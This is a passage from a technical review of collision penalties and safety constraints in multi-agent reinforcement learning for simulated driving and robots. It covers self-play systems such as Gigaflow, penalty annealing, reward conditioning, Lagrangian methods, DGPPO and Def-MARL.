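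Route length determines whether such a reward passes the first check. With a penalty of 100 and 1 point per metre, a crash halfway along a 150-metre route returns −25, which is worse than staying parked. A crash halfway along a 300-metre route returns +50.

Penalties for waiting have a similar effect, as with the robot stuck behind an obstacle. Under the manoeuvre policy's reward, a stationary car loses about 10 points per second, mostly for being below its desired speed. The penalty for a collision is 50 points, about what the car loses by standing still for five seconds.

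Potential-based shaping would avoid the first problem. If the potential is the number of metres covered, and drops to zero when the episode ends, a car that crashes after 500 metres loses the 500 points it had collected. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains one car on recorded traffic, uses a cruder remedy. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the return for that stretch with −5, so only progress from previous stretches can offset the penalty.

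Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 papers. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail kept the shaping separate from the true objective. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That process favours penalties that are easy to learn from, regardless of whether they reflect how bad a crash is. The terms used in driving rewards have not changed much since. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed terms and lane-centring terms among the most common rewards in work with CARLA.

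### Checking a multi-agent reward: SceneFactory

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that runs up to 256 traffic scenes at once. Each scene holds up to 16 cars, which all learn one shared policy. The cars make 30 decisions per second, and an episode lasts up to 50 seconds, or 1,500 steps. The reward has ten terms, whose weights took extensive tuning.

| Term | Points | When it applies |
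|---|---|---|
| Goal | +45 | within 3 metres of the goal |
| Collision | −6 | contact force of at least 25 newtons |
| Crash | −10 | rolling over, falling through the ground or straying over 100 metres from the start |
| Road edge | −20 | touching the edge of the road |
| Progress | +2 per metre | along the lane toward the goal |
| Lane-keeping | up to +0.08 per step | highest when centred and aligned |
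| Off-road | −0.5 per step | too far from the lane |
| Idling | −0.05 per step | below 1 metre per second |
| Time to collision with a car | up to −0.2 per step | −0.1 divided by the time in seconds |
| Time to collision with a road edge | up to −0.14 per step | −0.07 divided by the time in seconds |

Each of the first four events ends the car's drive. The time-to-collision terms stop growing when the car is half a second from contact. At that point the car loses 0.2 points per step, so in one second at that rate it loses as many points as it would for the collision itself.

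The calculations for these checks assume that a car drives at a constant 10 metres per second in the centre of its lane, with no other car or road edge close enough to matter, and that a collision halfway ends the drive. The parked car stays in the centre of its lane for the full 50 seconds and nobody hits it. Zhu and colleagues tested some routes with goals 10 to 100 metres away, so the table uses three lengths in that range. The last two columns apply their training discount factor of 0.99 per step.

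| Route | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Crash, discounted | Parked, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16 | 45 | 90 | 15 | 3 |
| 50 m | 50 | 45 | 157 | 37 | 3 |
| 100 m | 106 | 45 | 269 | 57 | 3 |

Without discounting, the reward passes the first check only on routes shorter than about 45 metres, where driving breaks even at about 23 metres per collision. With discounting, it fails at all three route lengths, because the parked car collects its points slowly over 50 seconds, while the moving car collects most of its points within the first few seconds. For driving to break even at a 16-year-old's crash rate without discounting, the collision penalty would have to be about 250 million instead of 6.

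The parked car has a positive return because the lane-keeping reward outweighs the idling penalty by 0.03 points per step. If it stops more than 1.2 metres from the centre of the lane, however, it loses points by waiting. At 2 metres, it loses 6 points, the same as the penalty for a collision, in about seven seconds.

The trained cars drove far more safely than one might expect from these figures. On the routes of 10 to 100 metres, 87% reached their goal and 5% collided with another car, or roughly one collision per kilometre if the average route was 55 metres. A car that crashes halfway along the 50-metre route scores 107 points less than one that reaches its goal. Only 6 of those points come from the collision penalty, and the rest are lost because the crash ends the drive. Failing the first check therefore means that driving earns more than staying put even when the car can't drive safely,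 not that the car will seek out crashes.

In their checks, Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car is safe, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. The checks also don't account for changes in the crash rate as the other cars learn. A reward that favours parking early in training may therefore favour driving later.

A reward without shaping can pass the first check more easily. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), each car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores −0.75, below the 0 for staying parked. But collisions do not end the episode, so a car that hits another and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked.

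### Penalties that grow with the severity of the crash

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty treats a light bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One remedy is to vary the penalty by who or what the car hits. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but adds 25 for reaching the destination.

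Other rewards base the collision penalty on speed. LeTS-Drive's penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. It is 500 at a standstill and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. Like the v² term, a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a gentler formula, C × (1 + 0.1v), where the weight C varies randomly between cars. At the highest weight, 1, a collision at 15 metres per second subtracts 2.5 points. The cars earn 0.25 points per waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the collision cancels the reward from ten waypoints, or about 750 metres of driving at that speed.

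A car's own speed is a poor measure of severity when both vehicles are moving. Two cars that touch while travelling in the same direction at 20 and 19 metres per second hit each other at only 1 metre per second. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) therefore use the difference in speed. They simulated three vehicles in a row. The first brakes as hard as it can, the last does the same after a short delay, and only the middle one learns.

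They divide the harm from each collision between the two vehicles according to their masses:

harm to vehicle 1 = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × (difference in speed)²

The lighter vehicle takes the larger share of the harm, and the two vehicles' shares add up to the squared difference in their speeds. The collision penalty is proportional to that square. The reward also includes penalties for short gaps, short times to collision and jerky braking, plus a bonus for stopping without a collision.

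This penalty can change which manoeuvre is best. If the middle vehicle can take either one impact at 6 metres per second or two at 3, the harm is 36 for the single impact and 18 for the two combined. A fixed penalty would favour the single, harder impact. Braking as hard as possible can also be a mistake, because the middle vehicle brakes sooner and harder than the one behind, which may then hit it.

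In one test of 5,000 emergencies, Wang and colleagues deliberately used a partly trained policy. They compared it with a formula for the least harmful constant braking force, and with a hybrid that predicts the harm from each method and uses the less harmful one.

| Method | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant braking | 85.3% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy | 74.7% | 12.2 |
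| Hybrid | 59.9% | 7.4 |

The learned policy collided less often than the formula but did more harm, because its average collision was about 40% more severe. Comparing collision rates alone would have made the learned policy look safer. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with a fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the severity term contributed.

Scaling penalties by severity sets their relative sizes, but the designer still has to choose the overall level. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. US transport officials valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. In the AAA Foundation's data, about 0.35% of drivers' crashes were fatal, so the risk of death alone makes an average crash cost about $41,000. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, driving breaks even at one crash per 41,000 km, which is much closer to human crash rates than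 the break-even rate for any of the published rewards.

### Why a realistic price is hard to learn from

A beginner that crashes once per kilometre would earn $1 and lose $41,000 over that distance. It would correctly learn to stay parked, and so would get no practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which is the driving version of freezing. They reply that the penalty for a crash is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. The designer could instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value during training.

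The penalty can rise only as fast as the driving improves. At $1 per kilometre, a policy that crashes every kilometre will keep driving only if the penalty is below $1. For one that crashes every 100 km, the penalty must be below $100. By the time the penalty nears its full value, crashes are so rare that the return is very noisy, as in the overtaking example. For one-kilometre trips with one crash per 41,000 km, the return's standard deviation would be about $200, compared with earnings of $1 per trip. Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and they left it to later work to show that a reward passing their checks is practical to learn from.

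## Cars trained against copies of themselves

In self-play, the other cars are driven by the policy that is learning or by earlier versions of it, so they improve as it does. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) uses self-play to train cars to merge. It starts with a small crash penalty and raises it during training, a method known as penalty annealing.

### Raising the penalty during training

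Tang's cars start in one of three lanes and have to reach one of three destinations, which means many must cross paths. Up to ten other cars are on the road. A car gets 100 points for completing the merge, loses 500 for a collision and loses 250 for leaving the road. It also gets 0.1 times its speed in metres per second, up to 15 metres per second. If this reward applies at each of the ten steps per second, it comes to one point per metre.

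Both penalties began at 100 and rose steadily to their final values over the first 1,000 updates, roughly the first tenth of training. The next table shows why this helps. It assumes that the route is 300 metres long, that failed attempts end in a crash halfway, and that a parked car earns nothing. It ignores discounting and the smaller reward terms.

| Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Success | Success rate needed to beat staying parked |
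|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 400 | none |
| 300 | −150 | 400 | 27% |
| 500 | −350 | 400 | 47% |

At a penalty of 500, a car early in training that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts does better by standing still, so it gets no practice at merging. At a penalty of 100, even a car that crashes every time earns more than a parked one, and it earns more the farther it gets before crashing, so it learns to drive first. Avoiding other cars becomes more important as the penalty rises, and by then the car avoids them often enough for driving to remain worthwhile. Raising the penalty gradually also gives the critic time to adjust its predictions.

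Tang chose the penalties by hand and did not train a car with a fixed penalty of 500 for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Adding new partners in stages

Training had three stages. In the first, all the other cars followed fixed rules for keeping their lane, adjusting to the car ahead and changing lanes when the gap was large enough. In the later stages, most of them used learned policies instead. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate over 250 trials, with the collision rate in brackets.

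| Policy | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half first-stage cars | Final training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | not tested |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | not tested |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The first-stage policy collided three times as often when half the traffic consisted of copies of itself, which were absent from its training. Tang explains that a learner can become extremely aggressive if rule-based cars always give way, so two such learners are a danger to each other.

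The final policy did best in the mix it had trained with. In purely rule-based traffic, it was no better than the first-stage policy.

### Gigaflow: a different penalty for every car

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single network controls every road user. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They estimate that training costs under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at less than $8,000.

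| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with a weight from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight, from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight, from 0 to 1 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or jerk | −weight, from 0 to 0.1, for each limit exceeded |
| Lane position, direction, forward motion, reversing and time | small amounts per step |

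Each road user draws its weights at random at the start of an episode, and the network receives them as part of its input, a method called reward conditioning. Suppose that cutting into a gap at 5 metres per second saves a car time worth 0.05 points but carries a 2% risk of a collision. With a collision weight of 0, the average penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the car should go, but with a weight of 3 it is 0.02 × 3.5 = 0.07, so the car should wait. Without the weight in its input, a network would have to act on the average weight of 1.5, which gives an average penalty of 0.04, so every car would go.

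With conditioning, one network learns both bold and careful driving, and designers can choose a style after training by setting the weights. A car cannot see the other cars' weights, so it has to be ready for partners of either kind. Random weights may also provide some of the benefit of annealing, because cars with a low weight have little reason to freeze, so the shared network keeps learning to drive.

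Training also included some erratic agents. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The network did not learn from these agents' experience, so they served only as difficult traffic for the other agents.

To measure safety, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each world and gave them all the highest weights for collisions and leaving the road. They removed the random variation in how the cars responded to the controls and let the cars make 15 decisions a second, up from about 3 in training. They also made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side to add a safety margin. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, which included both collisions and leaving the road. The researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. But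 the simulated cars met only careful copies of themselves, so the test does not show how safe they would be among people.

The largest collision penalty, at 20 metres per second, is only 5 points, the same as the reward for five waypoints. A penalty this small avoids most of the noise in the overtaking example, but it is far too small by the break-even check for driving rewards. The cars still crashed far less often than the reward would justify, probably because avoiding a crash usually delays them only briefly. A modest penalty can be enough when driving safely loses so little reward and the car has had enough practice.

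The policy also did well in traffic it had not trained with. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded street scenes, the other cars followed their recorded routes while a rule-based model controlled their speed. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

### A smaller reproduction in Tartu

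Sisask and colleagues partly reproduced this system on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The first, Deep Sets, is similar in design to Gigaflow's and was trained on 630 years of driving. The second is a Transformer, which can relate every object in the scene to every other, and was trained on 57 years.

The collision penalty grows with speed and with each car's random weight, which lies between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty is 2 points, equal to eight waypoint rewards, and no route has more than eight waypoints. A car with a weight of 0 receives no collision penalty at any speed, whereas in Gigaflow the speed-dependent part of the penalty always applies.

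A collision ends the car's drive only if the collision penalty's weight is at least 0.5, so the total points lost jump at that weight. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second has four waypoints left, worth 1 point in total. With a weight of 0.49, it loses 0.98 points for a collision and can still collect the waypoints. With a weight of 0.5, it loses 1 point for the collision and 1 more for the waypoints it can no longer collect.

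The random weights produced different driving styles. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. If one car had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference, so a high weight could not fully protect a car. Raising the weight above 0.25 had no further effect on how often cars hit the edge of the road. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a small penalty is enough because cars gain little from hitting the edge.

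The next table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is out of 100 and combines progress with deductions for infractions. The other columns give the rates of collisions with vehicles and of red-light violations.

| Routes | Score: Tartu | Score: Gigaflow | Collisions: Tartu | Collisions: Gigaflow | Red lights: Tartu | Red lights: Gigaflow |
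|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing routes | 29 | 93 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

The Transformer's collision rates were broadly similar to Gigaflow's, so collisions do not explain why the Transformer scored much lower. In Waymax, however, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and Deep Sets in 4.32%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

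### Which failures come from the collision penalty

Some of the Tartu policy's failures in CARLA are deadlocks. The policy starts to pass the car in front while another car is coming the other way. Both brake in time to avoid a collision, but then neither moves, so the route remains unfinished. The policy got stuck in 17% of scenarios, including those where it stopped in the middle of a tight turn.

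The reward helps explain why waiting can look better than moving. Sisask and colleagues tested the policy with all weights at their maximum, so a collision at 1 metre per second is penalised 1.1 points. If the car has two waypoints left, worth 0.5 points in total, pushing ahead beats waiting only if the other car gives way at least 69% of the time. The small reward for forward motion hardly changes this, because a car that waits 40 seconds misses only 0.1 points. In these deadlocks, the oncoming car was one of CARLA's own, which would not necessarily give way where a copy of the policy might. The researchers conclude that their policy relies too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

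Other failures involve contact. In Waymax, the policy sometimes left too little room when passing another vehicle or drove too close to the edge of the road. The reward has no proximity penalty, so the cars had no lasting incentive to keep a margin, as with the robot arm that reached past pillars.

The red-light violations are unrelated to the collision penalty. In training, a car loses points if it touches a red stop line, but the line spans only the lane that enters the intersection. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This caused about 16% of the 110 violations that the researchers reviewed. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training environment, also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights,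 although its training rule seems to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The policy also ignored stop signs because the reward had no term for them. The researchers left this term out because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. Of the 117 violations they watched, 14% created a dangerous situation. In most of the rest, there was no other car to give way to.

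Another test shows that cars can avoid collisions without following traffic rules. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which two copies of the policy would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on a main road and the other was behind a stop line on a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies had learned to coordinate with each other, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

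### Safe among copies, less safe in other traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how much a self-play policy depends on its partners. Their policy was trained with a reward that covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. They tested it in 1,000 highly interactive scenes selected from recordings of real traffic, where it controlled one car and they varied what controlled the others. At-fault collisions exclude those the other car caused, such as most rear-end collisions.

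| What controls the other cars | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Conditioned policy, normal | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Model trained to imitate human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Conditioned policy, cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Recordings of human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

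The policy collided eight times as often in rule-based traffic as among copies of itself. It did even worse among cautious cars, perhaps because it had learned to expect other cars to clear the way quickly. Its collision rate among recorded cars is partly due to the test, because recorded cars cannot react to the policy. But the model trained to imitate human driving had at-fault collisions in only 8.7% of the same scenes, so many of the policy's collisions were probably avoidable.

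The researchers also trained a policy with a fuller reward, which raised the collision weight from 0.5 to 3 and added terms for comfort, lane position and direction. This policy also rarely collided with copies of itself, but the gap between its collision rates with copies and with rule-based traffic was even wider than the first policy's. Longer training did not steadily close the gap for either policy. The higher collision weight therefore did not make the policy safe around unfamiliar drivers, at least when combined with the added terms. Neither reward included a proximity penalty, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped.

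Distelzweig and colleagues also tested their conditioned policy in rule-based traffic. It collided most often on the aggressive setting, but slightly more often on the cautious setting than on the normal one, although both had a collision weight of 3. The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself cause collisions.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Self-play gives cars no reason to prefer human conventions to others that work equally well. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding cars for driving as a large model of human driving predicts people would.

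In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used far less data. They trained a small network to imitate recorded human driving and then froze it. A second network learned through self-play, with an added penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the first. The reward itself was sparse, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The comparison with the frozen network gave feedback at every step, much as a shaping term would.

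The policies were tested in 10,000 recorded scenes, once with copies of the same policy controlling all the cars and once with the other road users repeating their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with recordings | Off-road with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
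| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and adding more made little further difference. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, which offset more than half the gain.

The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The largest change in speed fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. This may be partly because the cars drove more slowly, taking 64 steps per episode on average instead of 38. They also kept longer gaps and gave way more often. The reward treated a light touch and a violent crash the same, so the reduction in severity came from imitating people.

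These tests used recordings and simulated drivers, not people. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, even with human data.

### Three possible reasons for Gigaflow's success

Gigaflow's low incident rate could come from the number of collisions in its training data, from training each car under many different penalties, or from the variety of drivers each car encountered.

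The number of collisions during training surely matters. Tang's training lasted about 278 hours, long enough for one car averaging 10 metres per second to cover roughly 10,000 kilometres. At the human crash rate, that car would probably not crash. Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres would include about 1,900 crashes at the same rate, and probably included far more because many of its drivers were reckless.

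Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discarded about 80% of the data, keeping the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the critic predicted. This let training process 2.3 times as many steps per second. Without the filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes. This suggests that focusing on these moments helps, but they include more than collisions.

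Distelzweig and colleagues found that more practice does not necessarily prepare a car for unfamiliar partners. But their policies had only about 320 years of driving, a thirtieth of Gigaflow's total, so more practice might still have helped. In the Tartu results, Deep Sets collided more often in Waymax than the Transformer despite having eleven times as much experience, but the two networks also differed in design, so this comparison does not settle the question either.

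The case for varied partners is stronger, because some experiments changed the partners and kept the reward the same. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars only against recorded human drivers. These cars had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Tang's policy improved in mixed traffic after it trained with learned drivers, though it had also trained for longer by then. Both results show that cars do better with the kinds of partners they trained with, but they provide less evidence about how cars do with new kinds of partners.

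The effect of varied penalties is the hardest to isolate, because when every car draws its own reward weights, each learner trains under many penalties and also meets many kinds of partners. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rewards and dynamics, notes that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the conditioning inputs to one shared network. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also randomizes the reward weights and credits the resulting mix of drivers with making its policy more robust. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained versions without random weights, but this removes the variety in penalties and partners at the same time. They compared these versions by their combined error on three benchmarks, which also counts failures other than collisions.

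Separating the effect of a car's own weights from that of its partners' weights would require training one group of careful cars among partners with random weights, and another group with random weights among careful partners. Both groups would need to drive the same amount in training and then be tested with drivers that neither had encountered. Neither the Gigaflow nor the Tartu researchers ran this comparison.

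## Replacing the fixed penalty with a constraint

In almost all of these systems, the designer chose a collision penalty, or a range of penalties, and learned only after training how often the agents collided. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on collisions, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agents stay within it.

### How training sets the price

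The constrained problem is

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the average task return of policy π, C is its average number of collisions per episode and d is the limit. Most algorithms fold the limit into a single score:

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a collision penalty, because each collision lowers the score by λ points. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself, with a step size η:

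λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Suppose the two robots crossing a room are allowed at most two collisions per 100 crossings. λ starts at 0, rises by 0.5 for each collision per 100 crossings above that limit, and falls by 0.5 for each one below it. The collision counts here are invented.

| Update | Collisions per 100 crossings | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | +3 | 7 |
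| 3 | 4 | +1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | +0.5 | 6.5 |

At update 4 the robots are exactly at the limit, but λ is at its peak because it is a running total of past excesses. The robots therefore become more careful than necessary, and λ falls until they collide too often again.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces these swings to the running total and damps them with two extra terms, one for the current excess and one for its rate of change. A large λ can also make the policy updates too big, so *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole score by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, this gives the task return a weight of 0.1 and collisions a weight of 0.9, which keeps the updates moderate but shrinks the task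 signal.

The multiplier λ responds slowly when collisions are rare. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 episodes and the algorithm updates λ after every 1,000. If the policy starts colliding five times as often as allowed, about 61% of batches (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) still contain no collision, and λ falls after each of those batches. A constraint gives the algorithm no more information about accidents than a fixed penalty does.

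### From one agent to several

Early single-agent experiments showed why learning the penalty weight was attractive. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with several fixed penalty weights. At a weight of 1 the robot ignored the safety limit, and at a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) added that a large fixed penalty may overwhelm an agent early in training, a problem Tang addressed by raising the penalty on a schedule. A learned multiplier that starts at zero rises without a schedule.

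*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced two algorithms that apply these ideas to teams of agents. In one of them, MACPO, the agents update one after another, and each accounts for the changes its teammates have just made. Each agent looks for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If no such change exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. In theory, every update stays within the limit, but *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that in practice, sampling error and approximations break this guarantee for individual trajectories.

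The other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives each agent its own multipliers and updates them alongside that agent's policy. It needs less computation than MACPO, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee hard safety limits.

### A limit on the average and a limit at every state

Robots can meet a limit on average collisions and still collide every time in a particular situation. If two of every 100 crossings start beside a narrow doorway, and the robots always collide there and nowhere else, they meet a limit of 2%. Averaging over a team can also obscure failures by one member. Eight drones with an average collision rate of 1% may include one that crashes in 8% of episodes and seven that never crash.

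Setting the limit to zero closes this gap, since no episode can have fewer than zero collisions and offset a bad one. But then C − d is never negative, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. With the collision counts in the table, λ would reach 14.5 after eight updates. The updates that collisions cause grow in proportion to λ, which brings back the noise of a very large penalty.

Two methods from a group at MIT aim for zero violations without a growing multiplier.

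### DGPPO: limiting how fast an agent uses up its margin

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced DGPPO, which learns a control barrier function together with the policy. A barrier function scores how close a state is to danger and limits how quickly an agent may approach it. Engineers usually design one by hand from a model of how the robot moves.

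DGPPO starts from a simple measure, h, which is the distance at which two agents touch minus the actual distance to the nearest agent. It is negative while they are apart and positive when they overlap. A network then learns V, the highest value that h will reach from now on if every agent follows its current policy without random exploration. If V is −0.10, the agent will never come closer than 0.10 to touching another. The barrier condition is

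V(next step) ≤ (1 − a) × V(now)

with a = 0.3. From −0.10, V may rise to −0.07, then to −0.049, then to about −0.034. The agent can use up at most 30% of its remaining margin in one step, so the margin never reaches zero. If V is already positive, the condition requires it to fall by 30% per step.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agents run their policy with the usual randomness, which shows how well each action serves the task. They run it again without randomness, which provides the data for V.
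2. The algorithm checks every step against the barrier condition.
3. Where a step meets the condition, the policy gradient improves the task result. Where a step breaks it, the gradient ignores the task and reduces the violation.

At each step, the algorithm therefore optimizes either task performance or safety, so it does not need to set how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The safety updates still have a weight because one network has to learn both. This weight doubles halfway through training and again three-quarters of the way through.

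Each agent sees only neighbours within its sensing range. An attention module learns to give distant neighbours almost no weight, so V does not jump when one enters that range. V also assumes that these neighbours follow the same policy, so the agents, like the self-play cars, have no guarantee of safety around agents with a different policy.

An older method uses a barrier function as a filter that changes each action of an existing policy as little as safety allows. Zhang and colleagues show a case where an agent with such a filter stops permanently behind a large obstacle, because stopping is the smallest safe correction at every step. The DGPPO agent drives around the obstacle because it minimizes the cost of the whole trip.

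### DGPPO against penalties and multipliers

The main experiments covered seven three-agent tasks, such as reaching goals, forming a line and pushing a box together. Each method had three training runs per task, each tested from 32 starting positions. The safety rate is the share of agents that never break a constraint during an episode.

The fixed-penalty agents lost β points per unit of violation. The researchers tried several fixed values of β and a schedule that started β at 0.01 and raised it twice during training. They also trained MAPPO-Lagrangian with two starting values of λ and the original step size of 10⁻⁷. They trained it once more with a step size of 0.1, the smallest at which it did not ignore safety.

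DGPPO kept its safety rate close to 100% in every task and had the lowest task cost among the methods that were about as safe. The other methods tended to give up either speed or safety, and a setting that did well in one task could do badly in another. For example, the scheduled penalty was mostly safe with five agents but not with seven. MAPPO-Lagrangian with the larger step size had repeated spikes in cost and safety during training.

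Two of the three multiplier baselines in effect trained with a fixed penalty, because their step size of 10⁻⁷ was too small to change the multiplier λ much. With an average violation of 1, λ would rise by only 0.01 over 100,000 updates. Even so, the fixed penalties performed well against the multipliers. In a task where agents turn a heavy beam, the three best baselines were the fixed penalties of 0.02 and 0.1 and the scheduled penalty.

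DGPPO was not very sensitive to its own settings. Values of a between 0 and 1 gave similar results, but the agents became overcautious at a = 0, which forbids using up any margin, and unsafe at a = 1.2, which allows V to become positive. Larger weights on the safety updates slowed learning but hardly changed the final cost.

The researchers also tested changes to the method itself. When they replaced the learned V with the raw distance measure h, the safety rate fell by about 15% in one task. When they limited the average of the barrier condition, so that wide margins at some steps could offset violations at others, the agents were no longer safe.

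DGPPO needs twice as much data because it uses two sets of runs. When the best baselines got twice as much data in the beam task, some improved and others got worse, but none matched DGPPO. A DGPPO policy trained with eight agents also kept 98.5% of agents safe in a group of 512 at the same density, which still left about eight agents breaking a constraint in each episode.

### Def-MARL: a budget for the task

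In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), much the same team took another route. Their method, Def-MARL, gives the agents a budget z for the task cost and trains them to make the larger of two numbers as small as possible:

max(safety value, task cost − z)

The safety value is again the highest h that any agent will reach, so it is positive if someone will collide. A total of zero or less means that the agents stay safe and within budget. Here are three invented policies for crossing the room:

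| Policy | Safety value | Task cost | Total at z = 0.2 | Total at z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut close and collide | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep clear | −0.5 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Wait a long time | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Keeping clear has the lowest total under budgets of both 0.1 and 0.2, but only the 0.2 budget is achievable. The smallest safe budget is 0.18. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per unit of violation and one step of contact, cutting close would instead have the lowest total, at 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

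The formula subtracts z from the task cost rather than multiplying by it, so a large z does not enlarge the updates as a large λ does. During training, the algorithm draws z at random for each episode and gives it to the policy as an input, much as Gigaflow does with its reward weights. After each step, z falls by the cost just incurred. Once trained, each agent finds the smallest z at which its network still predicts safety and uses it to choose actions. In theory the agents should exchange these values and all use the largest, but in tests with three agents, exchanging them made almost no difference.

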